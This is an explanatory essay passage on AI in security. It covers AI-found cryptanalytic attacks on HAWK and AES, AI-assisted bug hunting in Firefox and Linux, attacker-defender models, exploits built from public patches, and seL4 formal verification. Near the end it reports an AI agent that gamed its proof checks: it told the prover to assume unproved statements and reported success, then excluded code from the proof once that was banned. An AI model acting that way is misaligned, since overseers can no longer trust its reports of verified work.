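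Even a capable model can give up on a search too early. When Anthropic ran several copies of Mythos on HAWK at once, one copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. In a separate project, the company asked the model to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the standard cipher since 2001. At first the model reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". After a researcher told it to keep looking for something new, it found an attack on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

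That attack is also an exception to the rule that a successful attacker can easily prove that the attack works. It would take about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it. The model devised it in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

We cannot judge how good human reviewers are from HAWK alone. The attack on it was one of the two strongest results Anthropic reported, and a fair estimate would also count the schemes that the model attacked without success. Full AES, which has had far more scrutiny than HAWK, remains unbroken. Ducas says that a human reached similar results on HAWK later in the same week as the model, and Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) soon published an attack that needs a search in about three-quarters as many dimensions as the best earlier proven method. Human reviewers might well have found the weakness before HAWK became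 a standard.

Stronger searchers can also help the defender. Take the scheme whose probability of having an attack had risen to 33 percent. If an AI system with a 90 percent chance of finding any attack that people had missed then searches and finds nothing, the probability falls to about 5 percent. Saarinen (2026) makes the same point in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*: "AI can't find bugs that aren't there". But it is hard to know that the system's chance is 90 percent, because the attacks that people missed may also be hard for machines to find.

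### Cheap defense, expensive attack

Cryptography is still one of the best cases for the defender. An ordinary desktop computer makes or checks a HAWK-512 signature in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while even after the new attack a forger needs around 2⁸¹ operations. The defender can widen this gap by moving to HAWK-1024, which roughly doubles the time to sign and to check. By heuristic estimates, the move multiplies the attacker's work by more than 10¹⁹ and restores almost all the security that the designers had claimed for HAWK-512.

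HAWK's designers withdrew it because they concluded that it could no longer compete. The larger version has signatures of 1,221 bytes instead of 555, and NIST (2025) had said that any new lattice scheme would need to significantly outperform the two it had already chosen. The designers had knowingly taken a risk for efficiency, and Ducas says they went "one step too far". A larger safety margin would have protected HAWK from this attack, but it would also have removed the reason for using the scheme.

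No security margin is enough if an attack's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the key. In an earlier NIST competition, researchers completely broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) proposed a polynomial attack in June that relied on four unproved assumptions. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with the help of AI models and traced a failure to one of the assumptions. When the size of a toy version doubled, a quantity that governs the number of attempts needed rose about 360-fold, much too fast for the claim to hold. HAWK survived only because a particular piece of the attack's number theory was wrong.

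Cryptographers also try to narrow the claim they must defend. A reduction is a procedure that would turn any successful method of forgery into a way to solve a chosen mathematical problem. If the problem is hard, every method of forgery fails, including those nobody has thought of. The defender still depends on the universal claim that no feasible algorithm solves the problem, but researchers can concentrate their attacks on one well-defined target.

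HAWK had such a reduction, and *On the quantum security of HAWK* (2023) extended it to attackers with quantum computers. In the chosen problem, the solver receives short vectors from a lattice and has to produce one more. Other researchers found a symmetry that turned the supplied vectors into new ones, which made the problem trivial. In response, the designers changed the problem to exclude such answers.

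Another limit of the reduction was that it could support only HAWK's general design, not its key size, because the problem it relies on is easy to solve at the sizes HAWK uses. Bos, Bronchain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *HAWK*, the scheme's specification, and say that avoiding it would have required larger keys. This did not break the scheme, because there was no known way to use a solution to forge a signature. The designers instead chose the key size based on their study of known attacks, and the attack of July 2026 undermined that choice.

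A defender can also replace a broken scheme. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists eight other candidates, based on four families of mathematics other than lattices. With several schemes available, the defender needs only one that resists attack, so the claim to establish is existential. But someone has to find and publish the weakness before an attacker uses it. Users must also stop accepting signatures from the broken scheme, or a forger can keep exploiting the weakness.

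### Is inventing an attack hard too?

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming Security by Obscurity*, disputes the principle that a defender must guard every line of attack. Claude Shannon wanted ciphers that would withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman instead assumed that the attacker's computing power is limited, and modern cryptography grew from that change. Yet cryptographers still assume that the attacker will find any feasible attack that exists. Pavlovic calls this imagined attacker an "omnipotent programmer" and asks why anyone should consider it more realistic than an omnipotent computer.

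Devising an attack means searching through possible programs and ideas, which can be hard even if the finished program runs quickly. Pavlovic calls this difficulty logical complexity and proposes measuring it. He also proposes looking for "one-way programming", meaning systems that are easy to build but hard to derive an attack from. This is a research proposal, and he does not claim to have built such a system.

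HAWK supports his premise, because the weakness was there throughout the review and the experts looking for one did not find it. But the difficulty of inventing an attack is a less dependable protection than the difficulty of searching for a key. Cryptographers can estimate how many operations a known attack needs, but nobody in 2023 could have estimated how much thought it would take to find a better one. An attacker also has to repeat a key search for every key, whereas an attack invented by one person can be copied by everyone else, and Anthropic published working code. $100,000 is also a small sum for a government that wants to forge signatures.

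Pavlovic adds that the advantage shifts to the defender once an attacker is inside a system, because the attacker must hide every trace and the defender needs to find only one. This helps less against forgery, because signatures made with a recovered private key pass every check. The defender would have to notice something else, such as a payment the key's owner never made.

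## Firefox in 2026: can every flaw be found?

HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme because nobody was using it yet. Mozilla, which makes the web browser Firefox, has about 200 million users and must repair its product while they are using it. A browser runs code from every website its user opens, and a flaw can let a hostile site read the user's files or steal saved passwords. Mozilla would like to say that no page can do this. Nobody can test every possible page, but a defender can search the program for flaws and fix them. In 2026 Mozilla began doing this with the latest AI models, and concluded that defenders might one day find every flaw.

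### Fixes before and after the AI searches

The first search used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. The next search used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that also found the attack on HAWK. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws from that search.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Apart from the 271, the April total includes 41 flaws that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found by other searches. Of those 111, Mythos Preview found about a third, which were fixed in other releases. Other models found about a third, and older methods such as fuzzing found the rest. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs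 and watching for crashes.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws "high", 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on how the program crashes, without building an attack. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection, so a high rating does not mean that the flaw alone was enough to take over a computer. Of the flaws that Mozilla has described publicly, one was 15 years old and another 20, so a great deal of fuzzing and expert review had missed them.

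Mozilla's earlier experiments, with models such as GPT-4, had produced too many false alarms. A plausible but wrong report takes little effort to generate, but a programmer can spend hours dismissing it. Mozilla's new system makes the model write and run a test case for each flaw it suspects. The test case is a certificate, because anyone can run it and watch Firefox fail. A search that finds no flaws in a file produces no such certificate.

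Mozilla moved to a faster Firefox release cycle in September, and in October it changed how it lists flaws. It used to group many of the flaws it found itself under a single CVE, the standard identifier for a publicly listed software flaw. Since Firefox 158, released on October 13, it has given each one its own CVE, as Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) explains. CVE counts from then on are roughly comparable with April's total of individual flaws, but earlier counts are too low, including the 76 flaws that Antipov (2026) reported at the end of September in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*.

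Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them rated high (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). In November, Firefox 160 fixed 99 (窓の杜, *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース*, 2026), a small update a week later fixed 2 more (Mozilla, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1*, 2026), and Firefox 161 fixed 110 (OpenNET, *Релиз Firefox 161*, 2026). Those three releases bring November's total to at least 211, about half of April's and seven to ten times the monthly rate in 2025.

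Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), members of Mozilla's security team, point out in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts alone do not reliably measure security, because software companies don't have to list flaws they discover themselves. The number of fixes also depends on how hard people are looking. A fall from 423 to 211 could mean that few flaws remain, that the remaining ones are harder to find, or that Mozilla searched less.

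### Mozilla's case that the flaws will run out

Mozilla says browser makers privately accepted for years that they could never eliminate attacks, so they tried to make each attack so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford one. Automated tools missed many flaws that skilled people could find by reading the code, but such people were scarce. An attacker could devote months of expert time to finding one flaw anywhere in Firefox, while Mozilla could not examine every part of the browser that closely.

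Mozilla argues that AI has closed this gap. It says it has found no kind of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview cannot, so a defender can now afford an expert search of the whole program. The model has also found nothing that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla therefore doubts that stronger models will uncover new kinds of flaws beyond human understanding. People design programs like Firefox in modules so that they can reason about them, which limits how complicated the flaws can be. Mozilla writes that "the defects are finite" and expects defenders to be able to find them all.

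A finite number of flaws can still be too many to find. The evidence about human understanding is also weaker than it looks. Mozilla judges Mythos Preview to be about as capable as the best human researchers. If so, it would miss flaws that are too hard for them, and the flaws it finds would resemble the ones they find whether or not harder flaws exist.

Modules help, but some flaws arise only when several modules interact. Mozilla says its 15-year-old flaw depends on unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser. A program with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Mozilla's system targets a single file in each search. The model can follow connections to other files, but nobody could examine every combination this way. In May, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not yet found all the flaws in Firefox.

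### A model of two searchers

Garfinkel and Dafoe model what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender puts in D, where one unit finds one flaw on average. Nobody can find more flaws than there are, so the attacker finds min(N, A) and the defender finds min(N, D).

The model assumes that each side's finds are a random selection, independent of the other's. The defender has therefore missed any particular flaw with probability (N − min(N, D))/N. Multiplying this by the number of flaws the attacker finds gives the expected number that the attacker can use, because the defender has not found and fixed them:

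min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D))/N.

If the program has 10 flaws and both sides put in effort x, this becomes x(10 − x)/10. It rises from 0.9 at x = 1 to a maximum of 2.5 at x = 5, then falls to zero at x = 10. At first, extra effort helps the attacker, because two sides that each find a few flaws at random seldom find the same ones. Beyond x = 5, it helps the defender, who has by then fixed most of what the attacker finds.

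With N flaws, the number of usable flaws peaks at N/4, when each side has found half of the N. A defender who outspends the attacker three to one faces a third as many usable flaws, but that number still rises until the defender has found half of the N. Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more spending by both sides, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect such tools to help attackers for a while and defenders in the end.

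They give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern:

- Where the defender's coverage of a route is complete, an attack by that route achieves almost nothing. A fixed flaw, for example, is useless to an attacker who finds it later.
- With enough spending, the defender can completely cover every route.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage of at least one route than the defender.
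- The attack as a whole fails if it fails on every route, but achieves something significant if it succeeds on any one of them.

The second condition guarantees saturation, the point at which the defender has covered nearly every route an attacker could use.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land war. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one division, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there. The defender spreads out evenly because the attack could come anywhere, while the attacker concentrates. In their model, if each side has two divisions, the attacker gets the equivalent of 1.2 divisions across. If each has four, the figure is 0.8. If each has five, none get across, because the defender then has half a division at each point, which is enough to stop the one division that fits there. Software is different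 because a defender who finds half of the flaws still leaves the other half open to attack.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, 9 percent of the missiles get through. That is 9 of 100 missiles or 90 of 1,000, so the attacker always gains when both sides spend more. The defender could prevent this only by filling the sky with so many interceptors that no missile could pass, and the interceptors would get in one another's way long before that.

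### When one success is enough

The expected number of usable flaws is a good measure if each flaw helps the attacker a little more. But an attacker who needs only one flaw cares about the chance of having at least one, which follows from the same model. When each side finds exactly x of the 10 flaws, the attacker has no usable flaw only if both sides found the same x flaws.

| Flaws found by each side | Expected number usable by the attacker | Chance of at least one |
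|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The expected number of usable flaws falls steadily after the peak, but the chance that the attacker has at least one stays high until the defender finds the last flaw. That chance drops even more suddenly in a larger program. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 999, the attacker still has a usable flaw with probability 99.9 percent.

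A defender can therefore fix nearly every flaw and still leave an attacker almost certain to find one. Suppose Mozilla has fixed 990 of 1,000 flaws, and an attacker finds each flaw with probability one half. The attacker misses all ten remaining flaws with probability (1/2)¹⁰, so the chance of finding at least one is again 99.9 percent. Even if only one flaw remains, the attacker has an even chance of finding it.

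These examples assume a strong attacker. An attacker who finds each flaw with a probability of only 0.5 percent has about a 5 percent chance of finding at least one of the same ten. The protection users get from a nearly complete search therefore depends on how capable the attacker is. Mozilla can make Firefox safe from most criminals long before the browser is safe from an attacker with tools as good as Mozilla's.

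### Flaws that are harder to find

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none are left. In practice, searchers find the easy flaws first. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk examined this in a 2020 study of fuzzing across almost three hundred programs. They found that twice as many machines will find the same flaws in half the time, but finding linearly more new flaws in a fixed time takes exponentially more machines.

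This makes a large difference to the model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a searcher finds after one day on average, 100 that take ten days, 100 that take a hundred days, and so on. Each tenfold increase in effort then reveals roughly another 100 flaws, which is the kind of pattern that Böhme and Falk observed. After t days, an attacker has found a flaw with an average discovery time of T days, and an equally good defender has missed it, with probability

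(1 − e^(−t/T)) · e^(−t/T).

After ten days, the attacker can expect to have found about 33 flaws that the defender has missed: 23 ten-day flaws, 9 hundred-day flaws and 1 harder one. After a hundred days, the defender has found practically all the ten-day flaws, but the attacker can now use about 23 hundred-day flaws, 9 thousand-day flaws and 1 that is harder still. The total is again about 33, even though both sides have done ten times as much work.

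With this spread of difficulty, both sides can increase their spending for a long time without changing the balance. The defender gains only when the harder flaws run out. Mozilla's argument therefore depends on its claim that programs are "not arbitrarily complex", which implies that the flaws will run out fairly soon.

### Finding the same flaws

A fix does not help the defender if no attacker would ever have found the flaw. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers seldom rediscover a flaw a defender has found, so looking for flaws does little to reduce the number attackers can use. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this for cases where both sides find only a small share of the flaws. They describe the best study of rediscovery up to 2019, by Ablon and Bogart at the research organization RAND, as supporting Rescorla's view but not settling the question.

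The defender benefits when both sides find more of the same flaws. Suppose a program has 10 flaws and each side finds five. The attacker can expect to have 2.5 usable flaws if the two searches are independent, but none if both sides find the same five. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more in what they find than people do, because people search in more varied ways. The HAWK attack is an example of rediscovery, since a person reached similar results within days of the model.

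AI companies can encourage overlap by giving defenders early access to their strongest models, and Anthropic and OpenAI both run programs that do this. If attackers later search with the same models, they will mostly find flaws that defenders have already fixed. This works less well if attackers use a different model, or better instructions for the same one.

By November, Mozilla had been searching Firefox for flaws with Anthropic's models for about nine months. OpenAI then said that its GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in the browser, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of these may have been in new code, and Mozilla may have known of others. Still, it seems that months of searching with one set of models can leave many flaws for another to find.

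### New code

The model also assumes that nobody adds flaws during the search, but Mozilla releases new code every two weeks. Suppose new code adds 20 flaws a month, and each month the defender then finds half of all the flaws present. The number left after each month's search settles at 20. If the defender finds 90 percent, it settles at just over 2. In general, if new code adds b flaws a month and the defender finds a share s of those present, the number left settles at b(1 − s)/s, which is zero only if the defender finds every flaw.

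It helps to search new code before users receive it. Mozilla plans to have its system examine each change as programmers submit it. This may work better than searching old code, because each change is small and its author still remembers how it works.

AI may also increase the number of new flaws. In a footnote to its argument that the flaws are finite, Mozilla warns that as AI does more of the programming, code may become too complex for people to understand. Flaws could then become more complicated at least as fast as models get better at finding them. Mozilla says developers must keep critical software understandable to people. Its expectation that flaws will run out depends on this, but developers have a strong incentive to accept working code that nobody fully understands.

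### Estimating what nobody has found

A defender whose searches find fewer and fewer flaws needs a way to estimate what is left. Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published the solution in 1953. To apply the Good–Turing method to software, the defender must run the same search many times on one unchanged version of the program and record every find, including repeats. The chance that the next find will be new is roughly the number of flaws found exactly once, divided by the total number of finds.

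For example, suppose that 1,000 finds include 50 flaws that were found only once. Each of those 50 finds would be new to someone who had seen the other 999, and none of the remaining 950 would be. The chance that the next find is new is therefore about 5 percent.

The method measures the remaining risk from an attacker who searches the same way as the defender. It doesn't give the number of flaws left, because that 5 percent could come from one flaw that turns up fairly often or from thousands that each turn up very rarely. It is also little help in estimating the risk from an attacker with a different method, who may easily find flaws that the defender's search rarely turns up.

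Comparing two searchers' lists gives an estimate of the total number of flaws. If each finds 100 flaws and 20 are on both lists, the first searcher found a fifth of the second's flaws. This suggests that the first searcher's 100 flaws are about a fifth of all the flaws, for a total of about 500. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. But if both searchers tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low, which would make the defender overconfident.

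The decline in monthly fixes can also be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose Mozilla had searched equally hard every month from April to November and had found the same share of the remaining flaws each time. The fall from 423 fixes to 211 would then mean that it found about 9 percent of the remaining flaws each month and still had roughly 2,000 to find. These assumptions are certainly wrong, because the models improved and programmers added new code. But the calculation shows that when monthly fixes have fallen by half, nearly half of the original flaws can still be there.

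### Linux

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has shown no sign of running out of flaws. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes an August security conference talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili, a professor at Arizona State University. The Washington Post had reported that Claude Mythos found 479 flaws in the kernel, and Shoshitaishvili and a team of undergraduates used this result as a benchmark for older GPT models.

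At first the team found about 300 flaws. They attributed the difference to the organized sequence of steps Mythos followed in its searches, so they built similar sequences for three GPT models and found about 600. They then trained the models on the characteristics of known flaws and found about 1,000. By improving its methods, a small team with older models more than tripled its count.

Knowing the overlap between the lists would help in estimating the total number of flaws. If all 479 flaws were among the team's 1,000, the estimated total would be around 1,000, with few left to find. If only half of them were, the estimate would be about 2,000. But the increase from 300 to 1,000 shows that the first search was far from complete, which no one could have known from that search alone.

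The students found flaws faster than they could report them, because a useful report includes a detailed analysis and a proposed fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model omits this delay, since in it a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, somebody must understand the flaw, change the code without breaking anything else, and get the new version to users. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring, but many software projects have only a few volunteers.

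Tony Anscombe, who wrote the WeLiveSecurity article, hopes that discoveries will peak and then decline. AI could work through the software of the past thirty years, and developers could use the same models to check new programs before releasing them. He admits that this may be "misplaced optimism". The Linux results are compatible with this hope, but they don't show when the peak will come.

### Fixes that help attackers

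A fix can make a flaw more dangerous for a time. Firefox's source code is public, and a fix often appears there before users receive the version containing it. Anyone who studies the change may be able to work out the flaw in the old version. Mozilla keeps its detailed reports of flaws private for several months, but it can't do the same with code it has already published.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, an AI research group, tested how easily an attacker could exploit this delay. They report that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download and run, produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, using only information that was public when each version came out. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to obtain a file from the user's computer. Each attack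 cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The research cost much more in total, over $100,000, because it included building a realistic test environment and running many preliminary experiments. A similar effort against Google's Chrome browser also cost about $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They also say their results do not settle whether open models favor attack or defense overall.

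The experiment shows that the first of Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions can fail for days or weeks at a time. During that time, the defender's discovery exposes a flaw that the attacker might never have found alone. The more flaws Mozilla fixes, the more are exposed at any moment. If every fix became public a week before it reached users, 25 fixes a month would leave about 6 flaws exposed at a time, and 211 would leave about 50.

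Attacks on the most recent versions needed a separate, unpublished flaw as well as the published fixes. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159. Mozilla had apparently either missed it in its own searches or not yet fixed it. Closing that flaw should make later attacks of this kind harder, because an attacker will have to find another.

Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready for release, then release them quickly. They note that Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but their model took less than two days. Even an immediate release would not help users who put off installing the update.

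A defender can avoid this race by removing a whole class of flaws at once. In recent years, outside researchers had several times broken out of Firefox's protected area by tampering with shared objects that its more privileged code relied on. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case separately. It later found in the logs of its AI searches that the models had tried this route many times and that the new design had stopped them. Mozilla has also written parts of Firefox in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, but it says it cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code.

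## The seL4 kernel: proving that a class of flaws is absent

Mozilla closed one route out of Firefox's protected area by redesigning the code, without finding each flaw along it. The developers of seL4 did something similar for nearly a whole program. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and decides what every other program may do. A flaw in a kernel can expose everything on the computer. In 2009 the developers proved that seL4's code does only what its specification allows. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) write in *seL4* that, to their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

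The specification is a mathematical description of how the kernel should respond to every request and interruption. It leaves some choices open. For example, it allows the kernel to run any program that is ready, and the code then chooses by priority. The theorem is a universal claim:

∀b: if the code can produce behavior b, the specification allows b.

The proof also shows that the kernel never crashes, gets stuck in an endless loop, or lets a malformed request from another program subvert it. All of this depends on assumptions about the hardware and the other code involved.

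### Covering every input

A three-line program shows how a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. It stores key presses in ten slots, numbered 0 to 9:

```
count = 0
whenever someone presses a key:
    if count ≠ 10, store the key in slot[count] and add 1 to count
```

An attacker wants the program to write past slot 9, where it might overwrite something important. Testing cannot rule this out, because a keyboard with 100 keys allows 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of fifty presses. The check in the third line isn't obviously enough, because it stops the program only when count is exactly 10. If count ever reached 11, the program would keep writing.

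The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is "count is a whole number from 0 to 10". It is true at the start, when count is 0. Suppose it is true before some key press. If count is 10, nothing changes. Otherwise count is between 0 and 9, so the key goes into one of the ten slots and count rises to at most 10. The invariant is still true after the key press. By induction it is true after any number of key presses, so no sequence of keys can make the program write outside its ten slots.

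The proof has to cover every line that can change count. If a programmer later writes a line elsewhere that sometimes adds 2, count can jump from 9 to 11 and the check becomes useless. Klein and colleagues had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. To show that the kernel's lists of waiting programs stay intact, for example, they had to show that no other part of the kernel could damage those lists. Proving more than 150 invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the first of the proof's two stages.

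They used the same kind of reasoning to connect the code to the specification. They defined when a state of the code matches a state of the specification, then proved that whenever the code takes a step from a matching state, the specification allows a step to a state that matches the code's new one. The two therefore match after any number of steps. They did this in two stages, first connecting the specification to a detailed working model of the kernel, then connecting that model to the final C code.

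In the proof, programs running on the kernel may do anything with the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs, including those nobody has written yet.

### What the proof cost

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions. The proof has 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says it covers 7,500 of the lines of C, but not the code that starts the kernel or any of the assembly code.

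Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Of those 20, Klein and colleagues spent 9 on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. They estimated that proving a second kernel of the same kind correct would take 6 person-years.

Before the second stage of the proof began, students had used the kernel in several projects and developers had started adapting it to another kind of processor. This work uncovered 16 defects in the C code. The proof uncovered another 144, so the earlier work had found a tenth of the total. Many were simple typing mistakes, but some of these could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

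Changing a verified program can take a lot of work. The team designed and wrote one new kernel function in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. Another change affected less than 5 percent of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took a person-year. Mozilla released software too often in 2009 to have worked this way. But Klein and colleagues point out that a verified kernel no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs.

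### Choosing what to build

Checking that an arbitrary program is safe can be impossible, and even for neural networks of fixed size the problem is coNP-complete. But a defender who is building a system can choose a program whose threat space is small enough to reason about, as Dijkstra recommended.

The seL4 team did this partly by moving device drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as disks and network cards, out of the kernel. They also let other programs decide how to divide up memory, so they had to prove only that the kernel carries out those decisions correctly. Interruptions can normally arrive at any moment, which multiplies the cases to consider, so the team made the kernel check for them only at a few chosen points. They also avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, and verified the kernel only for computers with one processor.

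A UCLA project in the 1970s simplified its kernel so much that it ran about ten times slower. seL4 had no such slowdown. It passed a message between programs in 224 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable kernel with hand-written assembly code, although in 2009 the proof did not yet cover seL4's fast version of this operation. Klein and colleagues found that simplifying the kernel for the proof often improved its design.

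Because of these restrictions, until 2026 anyone who wanted the guarantee that programs could not leak information to one another had to fix a timetable for running them before the computer started, and could never change it. In June, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the seL4 proofs, delivered and verified a version that can switch between timetables. In the same month, after years of work, it completed the main proof for a version designed for computers that mix critical and less critical tasks, such as those in cars.

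Programs running on seL4 can still contain flaws, but the kernel is designed to stop a flaw in one program from affecting the others. A manufacturer can therefore run a large, unproven program beside a small critical one without finding every flaw in the large one.

### Memory-safe languages

Programmers can get part of this protection without writing proofs by using a memory-safe language. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) identifies unsafe use of memory as the main source of the largest class of security flaws. The compiler for a memory-safe language, which translates the program into instructions for the processor, prevents such errors automatically.

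Rust, which Mozilla uses for parts of Firefox, is one such language. Its compiler accepts a program only if it can show that the program handles references to memory safely, so it also rejects some harmless programs. When safety depends on a value known only while the program is running, the compiler adds a check. If count reached 11 in a Rust version of the keyboard program, this check would stop the program with an error before it could overwrite memory. The user might lose work, but the attacker would not gain control.

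Some tasks, such as controlling hardware directly, need operations that the compiler cannot check. Rust allows these only in sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer must make sure they are correct. In a June 2026 presentation, the Lean project, which develops a widely used proof checker, attributed about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software to unsafe code (Lean, 2026). Reviewers therefore know where to look first. A team at Google is developing a way to write proofs for those sections. Rust does not prevent other kinds of flaw, such as a missing password check.

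### Spectre

In 2013, Murray and colleagues added a proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot learn another program's information without permission. Böhme writes that an attack called Spectre violated this guarantee four years later.

Spectre exploits a technique processors use to save time. When a program could go either of two ways, the processor predicts which one it will take and starts on the next instructions early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched may still be in the cache, a small, fast memory. Suppose the discarded instructions fetched item A if a secret bit was 0 and item B if it was 1. An attacker who measures how long it takes to fetch each item can tell which one is in the cache, and so learns the bit. Repeating this reveals the rest of the secret.

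The theorem about seL4 was still true of a mathematical model of the computer in which instruction times did not vary. On a real computer, a program could learn another's secrets, although people had understood the theorem to rule this out.

Adding the missing property to the specification is difficult. Böhme explains that a rule against the kind of branching that Spectre exploits would not stop Meltdown, a related attack, and a rule that stopped both could miss shortcuts in future processors. The seL4 researchers are instead trying to prove "time protection", which is meant to prevent one program's activity from affecting how long another's takes. According to conference abstracts published by seL4 (2026), this proof is still in progress. Proofcraft completed a confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026, again under a published list of assumptions.

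Böhme concludes that people should assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws, even if someone has proved it secure. This is reasonable for whole systems, because nobody can prove that a mathematical model includes everything about a physical machine that an attacker could use. But the seL4 proof still left attackers with much less to exploit, since they had to find a weakness in something the proof assumed rather than a mistake in the verified code. Researchers have since proved some of those assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the compiled kernel correctly implements the C code, so users of that version do not have to trust the compiler.

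### Wrong proofs and narrow claims

Spectre did not show that the seL4 proof was wrong. A proof is wrong if its conclusion does not follow from its premises. A computer checks every step of a proof like seL4's, so a wrong proof can pass only if the checking program has a flaw. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) links to two August 2026 reports of such flaws in Lean and warns that AI agents are very effective at finding them.

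Lean's developers responded by adding four more checkers. The AI model Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, and proved that it accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming that set theory is consistent. If the reader runs all five checkers, anyone who wants to pass off a wrong proof must now find flaws in every one. But all five would accept a correct proof of a claim that is too narrow.

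In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote a program for SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers. The agent swapped two values in the formula for the encryption keys, but the program still passed all 1,190 of its proof checks because they covered errors such as overflows, not the order of those values. Even the opening exchange with another computer seemed to work. Philipp discovered the mistake only by connecting the program to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, which could not exchange encrypted messages with it.

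More checkers or more careful proofs would not have helped, because the proof had no error. People find that a claim is too narrow by comparing the specification with what they want, or by testing the finished program against something that does not share its assumptions.

### Cheaper proofs

Philipp's project also measured how much AI reduces the human effort needed for proofs. AI agents wrote almost all of a collection of security software, and a proving program checked 49,280 statements about its 77,700 lines of code. A junior programmer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write and prove a comparable version of one encryption module, while supervising the agent took about six hours. After allowing for time spent reviewing the work and preparing the agent's instructions, Philipp estimates that the human effort fell by a factor of 20 to 40. This estimate comes from a single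 comparison, and the proof for that module established only that it would run without certain errors, which is much less than the seL4 team proved.

The agent sometimes cheated. When it could not prove some statements about another module, it told the proving program to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, it excluded parts of the code from the proof.

AI systems improved quickly at harder proofs in 2026. In February, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) that a small model they had trained proved 52 percent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27 percent, on a different selection of theorems. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that two leading general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, failed to prove a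 seL4 theorem that human experts prove in three steps.

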